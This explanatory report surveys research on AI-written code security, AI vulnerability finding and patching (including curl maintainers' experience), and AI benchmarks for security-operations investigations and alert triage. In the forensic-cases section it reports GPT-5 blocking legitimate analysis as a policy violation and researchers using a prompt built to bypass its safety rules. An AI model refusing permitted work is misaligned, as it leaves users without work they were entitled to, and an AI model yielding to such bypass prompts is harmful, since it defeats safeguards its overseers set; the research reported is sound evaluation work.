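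In 13 of 22 comparisons between a family's small model and its flagship, the gaps didn't differ significantly. The small model did worse in eight, with a wider gap. In the remaining comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

CWEval is older than most of these models, so its tasks may have been in their training data. That could exaggerate the improvement, and the study cannot rule it out.

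### The earlier finding of "smarter, but not safer"

The Bochum researchers were revising a more pessimistic study that used the same tasks, *Smarter, but Not Safer*, by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues. It tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with ten programs per task. With ten attempts at a task, the newest versions had gaps of 10 points for GPT, 17.7 for Claude and 25.2 for Llama.

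Cannavale and colleagues called the progress of the two closed families, GPT and Claude, marginal, at about 5 points. That figure matches only the first step in each series, such as GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. By their own statistical estimates, the gap narrowed by 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude over all four versions. Llama did not change significantly.

They also concluded that closed models were improving while open-weight models stagnated. But Llama was the only open-weight family they tested, and all five open-weight families that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested narrowed the gap. With a single attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of 28 points, close to Llama 4 Scout's 29.6, so a closed model does not necessarily write safer code.

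### Why the averages and the family trends differ

#### The mix of models

Trends in Veracode's scores differ by model family. Claude Opus 4 scored 50% and Opus 4.1 scored 49% in 2025, and Opus 4.8 scored 62% in 2026. OpenAI's models rose from 59% for GPT-4.1 to 70% for GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 scored 68%. Qwen's large coding model scored 50% in 2025, and Qwen3.7-max scored the same in 2026.

This resembles the Bochum results, where OpenAI's large gain came with GPT-5, and GPT-5.6 Sol brought no further improvement. The mix of models therefore explains much of the apparent conflict, because an average over many companies can stay flat while two of the most widely used families improve.

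#### The few types of weakness

Veracode tests four types of weakness, and most models already did well on two of them in 2025, so the average can't rise much unless models improve on cross-site scripting or log injection. CWEval covers 31 types, and many of them became less common in newer models. Server-side request forgery, for example, declined in every model family.

Veracode left out path traversal, in which a user reaches files outside the permitted folder, because avoiding it requires knowledge of the specific application. Path traversal is one of the weaknesses that some models have improved on most. Cannavale and colleagues found it in 99% of the working code that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for those tasks and 44% of the working code that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote.

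#### The method of detection

It is harder to tell how much the detection method matters, because neither group ran both kinds of check on the same programs. Veracode says it chose weaknesses its analyser detects very accurately, but it gives no error rates. If the analyser made the same errors on every model's code, all the scores would shift but the trend would still be visible. The analyser could hide progress only if newer models protected data in ways it failed to recognise.

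Both tests included several of the same models, and the results for one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, can be compared on a single weakness, cross-site scripting. In Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model*, it avoided the flaw in 60% of tasks, whereas on CWEval none of its working code had the flaw. The difference could come from the analyser or from the tasks. Veracode's functions often don't show whether text came from an untrusted source, and CWEval has only a few tasks for each weakness.

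#### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, averaged 56% in Veracode's 2026 results, compared with 51% for other models. In the clearest comparison, GPT-5 scored 70% and GPT-5-chat, a version without reasoning, scored 52%. Veracode suggests that reasoning serves as an internal code review, but the two GPT-5 models may also differ in their training.

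Reasoning can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek narrowed its gap by 9.4 points with models that don't reason, and the MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot models improved even though they reasoned at every stage. Cannavale and colleagues switched off reasoning in GPT-5.2 to make it comparable with older versions. Its gap on a single attempt was 14.4 points, compared with 36 for GPT-4 Turbo and 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did reason.

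### Weaknesses that persist and weaknesses that return

All three groups found that models rarely prevent log injection. The models Veracode tested avoided it in 12% of tasks, and nearly all the working code on CWEval was vulnerable, regardless of model family or version. Each time, the program writes a user's message into the log without removing line breaks, so the user can make one message look like several entries.

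HTTP response splitting, a similar flaw in the replies a web server sends, is almost as persistent. GPT-5 avoided it in more than half of its working code, so models can prevent it, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain.

Other weaknesses came back after earlier versions had avoided them. The evidence is strongest for out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory it should not, because both CWEval studies found them in newer OpenAI models. In the tests by Cannavale and colleagues, the rate among working programs rose from zero for GPT-4 Turbo to 100% for GPT-5.2, and it was also 100% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers attribute the increase to newer models attempting more complicated memory handling where older ones wrote simple code.

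Santos de Moura and colleagues found a clear cause for another regression by reading the programs. In a task that searches text, older models wrote code that looked for the exact words the user typed. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated those words as a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. This extra feature makes the newer code vulnerable because some patterns take so long to match that one request can tie up the server.

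Gemini 3.1 Pro also had far more integer overflows (numbers too large for the space that holds them) than Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that models got wrong most often. Several of these categories were tested with only one or two tasks, so the exact rates may not apply to other code. But the results show that a better overall score doesn't guarantee that an upgrade is safer for a particular project.

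Pass rates also count mild and severe flaws equally. SiliconANGLE's *Study finds newer LLMs introduce more severe coding bugs* (2025) reports that SonarSource, which sells code-checking tools, tested five models on more than 4,400 Java tasks. The company warned that the latest models were getting better at coding benchmarks while introducing more severe flaws. Those models are now old, and Veracode's averages and the CWEval gaps would not show whether the problem has continued.

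### Results from autumn 2026

Veracode first reported substantial progress in its edition of 29 October 2026. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports an average score of 62% across 18 models, up from 56% in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%, and the lowest scores were between 44% and 50%.

The best score has changed by only one point, or less than one task out of 80, since GPT-5 Mini reached 72% in October 2025. Claude improved much more, with Opus 5.5 scoring 24 points higher than Opus 4.1 had a year earlier. The rise in the average therefore comes partly from other companies catching up with OpenAI, although the two editions also covered different sets of models.

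Nearly all of the gain since July came from log injection. Pass rates rose by less than a point each for cryptography and SQL injection, and by three points, to 18%, for cross-site scripting. If the four weaknesses count equally, the pass rate for log injection must have risen by about 20 points to lift the average by six. Models may be starting to fix a mistake they had almost always made, while cross-site scripting remains common.

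Small differences between versions deserve less attention. Veracode reported in August that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on Python, but with 20 Python tasks, that is a difference of three tasks. The overall gain of two points amounts to fewer than two tasks.

### Proposed causes of slow progress

Veracode blames old training code, training that rewards working programs, missing context, and developers' habit of leaving security until later. It presents no experiment that tests any of these causes.

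#### Old training code

Models learn from public code, much of which has security flaws, so they may reproduce those flaws. This would explain why models that different companies train separately all make the same log-injection mistake. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary code and one on code without the flaws.

The closest experiment tested SafeCoder, a 2024 method that Santos de Moura and colleagues cite, which gives models extra training on secure code. The models then avoided the weaknesses covered in that training more often, and their programs worked no worse. This shows that training can reduce the problem, but not that old code caused it.

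#### Training that rewards working code

Training a model to pass functional tests does not favor secure code over insecure code if both pass the tests. This argument is plausible and fits the persistence of flaws that ordinary tests never reveal, but it remains a hypothesis because none of these studies compared models trained with and without security tests.

Skill at attacking software evidently doesn't carry over automatically to the code a model writes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, a test of using flaws in attacks, compared with 47.9% for GPT-5.5, but its secure-coding score rose by only two points. These results weaken Veracode's 2025 suggestion that GPT-5 wrote safer code because OpenAI had trained it for hacking contests.

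#### Missing context

GPT-5.6 Sol avoided cross-site scripting in 60% of isolated tasks of the kind Veracode used in its first report. Veracode had argued there that models couldn't reliably prevent cross-site scripting or log injection because a single function doesn't show which data came from an untrusted source. It also thought models were unlikely ever to trace such data through a whole program. Missing context may make the tasks harder, but a model can sometimes make text safe without knowing where it came from.

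#### Knowledge that models don't use

The evidence is stronger that models know more about security than they apply. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested six models on CWEval and found that an explicit security instruction narrowed the gap and barely affected whether the code worked. Wu and colleagues saw the same effect from a one-sentence reminder to three of four coding agents.

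The choice of library affects how safe deserialization code is, as it does for code that checks login tokens. On CWEval, 80% of the working Python deserialization code was vulnerable, compared with none of the JavaScript. The Python prompt imports an unsafe file reader, and most models used it, although the same library has a safe one. The usual JavaScript reader is safe unless the programmer changes it.

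## How well models find and fix vulnerabilities

When a model searches existing code for vulnerabilities, false alarms are hard to control. Most code has no vulnerability, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real findings.

### Why rare flaws make precision hard

Suppose 100 of a program's 10,000 functions are vulnerable. A tool catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are real.

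The same tool would have a precision of 67% if 1 function in 10 were vulnerable, and less than 2% if it were 1 in 1,000. A tool that does well on a test set full of flaws can therefore waste nearly all the time a maintainer spends checking its reports on a mature project, where flaws are rare.

Even if the tool found all 100 vulnerable functions, its precision would rise only to 17%. To reach 90% precision, it would have to wrongly flag only 0.1% of the sound functions, instead of 5%.

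A second check on each alarm is a more practical remedy. The usual check is to build a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that triggers the flaw. If the check passed 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first tool's, 81 real alarms and about 25 false ones would remain. Precision would rise to about 77%, but the check would also reject nine real flaws that the first tool had caught.

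### What the benchmarks measure

The best-known benchmarks use real vulnerabilities that people have already found and fixed. In CyberGym, an agent gets a project's source code and a description of a past flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. SEC-bench tests agents on both triggering and repairing known flaws. PatchEval tests only repair, using flaws with CVE records.

Scores have risen quickly. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the best score on CyberGym rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. On PatchEval-Verified, Lbath and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84% of the vulnerabilities and DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, fixed 80%. Models still fail most of the time on harder tasks. On a benchmark of flaws in browser engines, Claude Mythos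 Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026, built a complete working attack in 14% of attempts, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 did so in 12%.

These scores measure the share of tasks completed, so they are closer to recall than to precision. Every task contains a flaw, so the agent never has to decide that a piece of code is sound, and the difficulty in the worked example doesn't arise.

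Prepared targets also make the work easier in other ways. The organisers have already made the software build and run, and a description of the flaw narrows the agent's search. The original fix is public, so it may be in a model's training data.

But a benchmark can also understate how well a system would do on real software. It gives credit only for the chosen flaw, even if the agent finds another, and it normally limits time and attempts. A company scanning for vulnerabilities can run several models for months, pick the projects where they do well, and report only the findings it trusts.

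### How many reports hold up in the field

Field results come from real software, where nobody knew the answers beforehand. Each figure below is the share of judged reports that were valid.

| Reports | Date | Number judged | Valid | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, an AI agent that tests web applications | June 2025 | 886 | 72% | The organisations that received them |
| Claude Mythos Preview, flaws it rated High or Critical | May 2026 | 1,752 | 90.6% | Mostly six outside security firms |
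| All reports to curl's bounty programme | To October 2024 | 477 | 15% | curl's maintainers |
| All reports to curl | Early July 2025 | About 50 | About 5% | curl's maintainers |
| Anthropic's scanner on curl | November 2026 | 45 | 11% | curl's maintainers |
| Reports to wolfSSL | October 2026 | No count given | 97% | wolfSSL |

The XBOW and wolfSSL figures come from Lbath and colleagues, and the Mythos figures from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The older curl figures are in *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) and *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), both by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer. He gave no total number of reports for 2025, but curl was receiving about two a week, so 5% of the reports received by early July would be two or three genuine vulnerabilities.

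The reports in the table went through different filters and the judges applied different standards, so the table is not a valid ranking of AI systems.

#### Who filtered the reports

XBOW's staff reviewed the agent's reports before submitting them, so the 72% reflects the work of both the agent and its reviewers. The security firms judged Mythos's findings before any maintainer saw them, so the 90.6% is a better measure of the model's own output.

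The 5% at curl covers everything people sent in, so it does not measure a model's performance. Stenberg identified only about 20% of the submissions as "AI slop", his term at the time for worthless machine-written reports. curl paid up to several thousand dollars for a confirmed flaw, which encouraged people to send reports they hadn't checked.

Kovacs (2026) explains in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that Anthropic's scanning service sends the model's reports, without human review, to projects that sign up for it.

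#### What the judges counted as valid

A vulnerability report can describe a real bug that does not affect security. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg breaks down the 45 findings that Anthropic's scanner reported as vulnerabilities.

| curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

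The scanner pointed to a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%. This is an excellent result if judged only by whether the reported errors existed, but curl's maintainers also asked whether an attacker could plausibly benefit from them. They had recently raised their threshold for a Low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. In the report that was completely wrong, the scanner had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it reported.

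Mythos overrated severity as well. The reviewers confirmed 1,587 of the 1,752 findings as valid, but only 1,094 as High or Critical, so nearly a third of the valid findings were less serious than the model had estimated. SecurityWeek reports that XBOW also tested Mythos and found it extremely good at auditing source code but inclined to overstate the practical relevance of its findings. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a month of testing by 11 experts at the security company. The experts considered whether an attacker could reach each flaw and whether other protections already blocked it, and judged only a fraction of the findings to be true exposures.

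#### What had already been searched

People and automated tools have examined curl for many years, so the obvious flaws are gone. As in the worked example, a tool will have lower precision on curl than on code that nobody has checked. The scanner rated 44 of its 45 curl findings Low, while the 90.6% for Mythos covers only findings that the model rated High or Critical. Mythos's less serious findings might have been correct less often.

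Scrutiny alone can't explain the differences in the table, because wolfSSL is also known for its security and has the highest rate. Its figure comes from the company's own post about an Anthropic scanning programme. An error in an encryption library may also be more likely to affect security than an error elsewhere.

Most of Mythos's findings had no outside review when Anthropic published the model's precision. In May, 21,119 of 23,019 candidates had not had one, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. By October, Anthropic had over 29,000 candidates from its latest models and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. The remaining candidates could have lower or higher precision, depending on how Anthropic chose which to review first.

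### How the view of curl's maintainer changed

In 2025 Stenberg was one of the best-known critics of AI vulnerability reports. Some reports described functions that did not exist and included invented crash records. According to LWN, he required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He then banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them publicly helped only a little. curl stopped paying for reports at the beginning of 2026.

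Careful users of AI were already getting better results. In October 2025, the curl project finished working through 809 possible issues from the AI tools of two companies, ZeroPath and AISLE. About 15% were real problems, as Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. The project had fixed roughly 120 problems that its own tests had missed.

Both the volume and quality of reports from the public rose in March 2026, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). daily.dev's summary of that post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, reports that the share confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to about 15% or 16%, roughly the rate before 2025. AI had therefore not made the average report more likely to be a vulnerability than when people did most of the work.

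Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, said that false reports to curl had practically disappeared since the spring. Most reports were now accurate and often included a good way to reproduce the problem, but they were much too long. AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds curl had received in recent months. He rejected the advice to ignore these reports, because that would leave users exposed to real flaws.

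His remaining criticism is that AI systems are bad at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability and how severe it is, though he says human reporters have the same weakness. Maintainers can quickly dismiss a report that describes an invented function, but the new, accurate reports of minor bugs take time to understand.

### What the systems miss

No one knows what share of the vulnerabilities in real software these systems find, so finding none is weak evidence that the code is safe. curl is an unusually clear example.

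On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote publicly that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security also listed no findings. AISLE then ran its own system on curl and sent 29 reports. Within days, curl's maintainers accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all rated Low severity (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). Fort works for AISLE and was advertising its product, but the maintainers judged the reports, and Stenberg had published the other tools' empty results beforehand.

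Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0* (2026) announced 24 security fixes in the release of 14 October, seven weeks after the scans that found nothing. One of the flaws was rated High, only the third curl flaw at that level since 2021. Some of the 24 may have entered the code after August, but it is unlikely that most did.

The same thing had happened in the spring. According to AISLE (2026), Mythos found one vulnerability in curl in May, and the attention led to a surge in reports and then to a release with 18 CVEs, the most of any curl release.

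These episodes also suggest how much results vary between scans. Anthropic's model reported no vulnerabilities in August, and its scanner reported five real ones in November. The code had changed in between, and Anthropic may have used a different model or different instructions, so this isn't a clean test of repeatability. The difference is still a good reason to scan important code more than once and with more than one system.

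Skilled people also affect how much a system finds. In about a year, AISLE's engineers and their AI tools found 35 curl vulnerabilities that received CVE records, more than any other group or individual. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the human team as well as the tools.

### How much systems can do alone

Lbath and colleagues, from NIST and two universities, compared results published up to November 2026 on two scales. The first is autonomy, which they define by the work left to a person.

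| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing |
| A1 | Advises a person, who takes every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps that a person sets |
| A3 | Plans and runs the task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without help |
| A5 | Also chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods |

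A person who checks the results afterwards does not lower the level. An A4 system may therefore still need a reviewer for every report.

The second scale is correctness, the share of delivered results that are right. At C0, most results are wrong, and the survey does not count the autonomy level. C1, "capable", means most results are right but each needs checking. C2, "expert", means results are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time where no expert rate exists. C3 applies the same standard to code that experts and automated tools had already examined for years.

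The survey rates four tasks separately. For each task, the table shows the highest levels supported by direct evidence from real software, one each for systems open to selected partners, systems anyone can sign up for, and open-weight models.

| Task | Selected partners | Public systems | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a vulnerability | A4, C3 | A4, C2 | A4, C2 |
| Proving that it is real | A4, C3 | A4, C2 | A4, C2 |
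| Writing a fix | A4, C2 | A4, C1 | A2, C2 |
| Checking a fix | A4, C2 | A4, C1 | A3, C1 |

The C3 rating for finding and proving flaws is based on Mythos. The public systems' C2 rating is based partly on Aikido Attack, a commercial agent. A security firm confirmed 96% of its findings. The evidence for open-weight models comes from a test on one production codebase, where 94.5% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports were true. Some systems inside the AI companies have also reached A5 for both tasks, at C1.

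Models quickly got better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In early 2024, they mostly carried out single steps that people had designed. Agents reached A4 for finding flaws by mid-2025 and for writing fixes in October 2025. Public systems reached expert correctness in finding flaws about nine months after the first system did, and open-weight models reached it about 14 months after the first system.

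The table records the best published result in each category, so it shows what is possible rather than what a typical user will get. Companies are also more likely to publish successes than failures. The evidence for the last row is thin, and public systems fall to A3 for checking fixes if the survey counts only results with details that outsiders can check.

AI agents did much of the survey's reading and scoring. Two of the researchers then reviewed every entry in the full map, which traces how each level was first reached, and agreed with the agents' autonomy level for 107 of the 119 entries they kept. In an earlier round, before writing down their scoring rules, they agreed on only 10 of 16. The boundaries between levels depend partly on judgement.

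### How often fixes hold up

A good fix removes the cause of the flaw without breaking anything else. A fix that blocks only the input used to demonstrate the flaw can pass the tests while other inputs still exploit it.

The lowest published failure rate comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, which repairs software for selected partners. Lbath and colleagues report that 0.53% of its fixes were later rolled back. This is encouraging, but people usually withdraw a fix because it breaks something, so the rate may miss fixes that leave the flaw in place. Human programmers also write such fixes. In a 2017 study that the survey cites, Li and Paxson found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes had not fully removed the vulnerability.

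Acceptance by maintainers is a stricter test, because someone who knows the code has read the fix. By October 2025, open-source projects had adopted 72 security fixes from Google's CodeMender agent. Maintainers have merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, a programme run by the security company Trail of Bits. Linux maintainers merged every fix that another agent, PortGPT, submitted for older versions of the kernel, though adapting an existing fix is easier than writing a new one.

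Other evidence is less favourable. Stenberg says that a few of the scanner's proposed patches for curl were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to analyse the report and write the fix. The survey also cites a benchmark in which a model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities while repairing old bugs, and a 2026 report in which 1Password says that models' patches for complex, new vulnerabilities are often flawed.

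Using a second model to check fixes helps, but its verdicts are not fully reliable. On a benchmark of real CVE fixes, a model's verdict matched a careful human reading in 85% of cases. At that rate, a person would disagree with about 15 of every 100 verdicts, without knowing in advance which ones.

### How many reports lead to a fix

A correct report protects nobody until the maintainer acts on it. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes by how they deliver their findings.

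| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Part of the project's own workflow** | | | |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days (2021)* | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| **Selected reports to outside maintainers** | | | |
| Google Project Zero (2019–2021)* | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Google Big Sleep (October 2026) | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain (February 2026) | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| **Bulk reports to outside maintainers** | | | |
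| syzbot, within 90 days (2019–2023)* | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet (November 2026) | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm (November 2026) | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly (November 2026) | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne (June 2025) | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

*These programmes did not use language models. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot find flaws by running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

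Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the flaws in selected reports but only 5% to 26% of those in bulk reports. Syzbot's bulk reports on the Linux kernel also had a low fix rate, before AI systems were sending reports.

Other factors besides the method of delivery probably contributed. Selected reports tend to concern more serious flaws, and some of the bulk reports were only weeks or months old when the researchers counted. Anthropic's two rows also differ in severity. Of the first 1,129 reports Anthropic sent directly, Mythos rated only 175 High or Critical, so maintainers may reasonably have put off the rest.

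By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 High or Critical flaws that Anthropic had reported. Their limited time is clearly part of the reason. Anthropic said that several maintainers were severely short of time and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. It also pointed out that most of the reports were recent and that it may have missed some patches.

Organisations that search their own code avoid some of this delay, because the people who receive the findings can also change the software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, and its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic reported both results in its account of its partners' work.

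curl has six people to assess its security reports. For several days in October 2026 they received about ten new ones a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The project then began asking people to report Low and Medium flaws in public, so that anyone could help to assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg calls this a survival strategy and notes that over 90% of submissions in recent years had quickly proved to be below High.

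Curl's maintainers assessed all 45 reports they received from Anthropic in November and dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems in under two weeks. Stenberg is still considering whether to leave the programme if its findings remain so minor.

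## How well models handle alerts, investigations and security questions

Many organisations have a security operations team that watches for attacks on their systems. Monitoring software raises an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern, such as a burst of failed logins. An analyst then closes the alert or escalates it for investigation. Investigators search the logs, which record what computers and accounts did, to find out what happened and who was behind it. The team then removes the attacker and repairs the damage.

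A missed attack can do far more damage than a false alarm, because the attacker can carry on unnoticed. But false alarms also leave a security team less time for real attacks. Freitas and Gharib (2026), in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, report that an organisation can face up to 232 incidents (groups of related alerts) a day, and that 51% are never resolved.

### Multiple-choice tests

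*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, contains two sets of multiple-choice questions about this work. For the 609 questions about malicious software, the model reads a log of what a malicious program did when run in isolation. For the 588 about threat intelligence, which is published information on attackers and their methods, it reads one of 45 reports.

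The models, all from 2025 or earlier, answered 23% to 34% of the malware questions correctly and 43% to 53% of the threat-intelligence questions. Their threat-intelligence scores were 5 to 10 points higher when they received the reports as text instead of images.

Strict marking makes these scores look worse than they are. A malware question has up to ten options, several of which may be right, and the model must choose all the right ones and no others. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 90% of the time would get full marks on about 35% of questions, if its errors were independent. Random guessing would score under 1%.

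CTIBench, an older test from 2024, combines multiple-choice questions with tasks in which models trace vulnerabilities to their root causes, predict their severity, and name the group behind an attack from a description of it.

Guessing hardly helps when the marking is this strict, although Microsoft (2025) criticises multiple-choice tests for rewarding it. A more serious limitation is that the questions leave out much of an investigator's work. Each one provides the relevant log, what to look for and the possible answers, whereas an analyst has to decide which logs to search and when to stop. Deason and colleagues acknowledge that their format doesn't test free-form answers or decisions about when to act, and they warn against treating the scores as a forecast of accuracy in a real company.

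### Tests of whole investigations

In a more realistic test, the model has to find the evidence itself. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and collected its logs in 57 database tables. Each of the 589 test questions starts from one alert and asks for a fact connected to another, such as the account an attacker used later. The model writes database queries, reads the results and submits an answer when it is ready.

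A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer earns 0.4 if it contains the last clue before the solution, and each earlier clue is worth 40% of the one after it. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 0.606, so it solved at most 60.6% of the questions, and fewer if it earned any partial credit. GPT-5.1 scored 0.582 and GPT-4o 0.293. The two leading models are about a year old, so current ones may do better.

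Reasoning helped more on investigations than on the multiple-choice questions. Microsoft found that GPT-5's score fell by nearly 19% at lower reasoning settings, while Deason and colleagues saw no dramatic benefit from reasoning models. Planning a series of searches may require more reasoning than reading a single log.

*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a later Microsoft benchmark, tests how well agents can read threat reports and write rules to detect the attacks described. It checks the rules against emulated attacks on Linux and cloud systems, and also scores the agents' decisions along the way.

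#### Complete cases and visible errors

A model can get most of an investigation right and still get the overall account of the attack wrong. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 25 cases from training platforms for junior analysts, with 229 questions in total. The models could run forensic tools on the evidence. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 81.7% correct answers per case but got every answer right in only 8 of the 25 cases. GPT-5 averaged 80.7% and fully solved five.

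Later questions often depended on earlier ones. A model that failed to extract a malicious document from a recording of network traffic, for example, couldn't answer the questions about that document. This dependence was the most common cause of failure for both leading models.

Most of the failures were also hard to see, because they were confident wrong answers that an analyst could catch only by checking the evidence. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed on 18.3% of the questions. It gave a confident wrong answer on 11.5%, and it ran out of turns on 5.2% and gave up on 1.6%, which a user would notice. For GPT-5, confident wrong answers made up about three-quarters of all failures.

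GPT-5 blocked some of the work as a policy violation, so the researchers used a prompt designed to bypass its safety rules. A security team using the model without that prompt might have received fewer answers.

The solutions to these cases were public, so they might have been in the models' training data. The researchers reworded the cases to reduce this risk, and also tested GPT-5 on four cases published after its training data ended. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly. This is only partly reassuring, because the new cases were probably easier. GPT-4o answered 15 correctly, well above its usual rate.

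These results don't measure how often models give ordinary people wrong advice about security and privacy. Someone who asks whether a message is a scam may describe it badly, and usually has no logs or expert knowledge to check the answer against. A mistake stated confidently could be even harder for them to spot than for an analyst.

### Sorting alerts

In their review of possible defences, Lbath and colleagues cite a Microsoft security operations product with 80% precision and a controlled test in which AI missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts. They rate the evidence for using AI in security operations as weak. Precision doesn't count missed attacks, so the two figures are compatible.

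The 40.4% comes from Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a company network under attack and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. GPT-4.1 received one alert at a time and could search the surrounding records before closing or escalating it.

The researchers compared five common ways of organising the model's work, then designed a sixth, called AIDA. The counts below are calculated from their published rates. The last row shows what would happen if a team ignored every alert.

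| Method | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short investigation | 91 | 1 | 92.6% |
| Step-by-step searching | 116 | 15 | 89.5% |
| Majority vote of three investigations | 122 | 3 | 90.0% |
| Investigation, then self-review | 115 | 65 | 85.6% |
| Investigation, then checking questions | 158 | 69 | 81.8% |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 | 98.5% |
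| Closing every alert | 225 | 0 | 82.0% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure because most alerts are harmless. The short investigation was right 92.6% of the time but missed two-fifths of the attack alerts. The method with checking questions was slightly less accurate than closing every alert.

#### Why the model missed attacks

The model often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. When it searched step by step, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts if its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% if at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour.

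Asking the model to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. Self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and the checking questions corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. During self-review, the model usually reinterpreted the evidence it already had instead of looking for more.

AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than the other methods do. One agent investigates and proposes a decision, a second challenges that decision without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA caught 84 more attack alerts than the short investigation and raised 11 more false alarms. It cost about 11 cents per alert, while the cheapest of the five earlier methods cost about 2 cents.

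Most of the drop in missed attacks seems to come not from the debate between agents but from how AIDA's first agent investigates, including its instruction to treat an empty search as an unanswered question. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the first agent working alone caught 93% of attack alerts, the same share as the full system. The other two agents mainly removed false alarms.

#### How far the 40.4% applies

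The figure is a share of alerts, and all 225 attack alerts came from a single campaign. A team that received the other 134 would very probably have found the attack. An attack that triggers only one or two alerts is easier to miss, but the test has too few such cases to measure that risk. Website scanning accounted for 220 of the attack alerts. Only two concerned an attacker gaining extra privileges on a machine, and AIDA missed one of them.

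The sample was also unusually easy in one respect. Two types of web-server alert accounted for 220 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a fixed rule that escalated both types would have missed only five attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The rule would have done better than AIDA on this sample, though it would be useless against an attacker who didn't scan websites. This makes AIDA's good result less impressive and the other methods' poor results harder to excuse.

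A second scenario with different attacks provides better support for AIDA. There, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones. AIDA performed as well on the 300 alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, as it did with GPT-4.1, but it caught only 9% of the attack alerts with the similarly small Llama 3.1 8B.

Jajodia and colleagues also tested alert sorting, with 135 alerts, and describe the four models' performance as strong. But each alert came with a recording of the relevant network traffic, so the models didn't have to decide where to look, the step GPT-4.1 got wrong in the other study.

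### Trials with analysts

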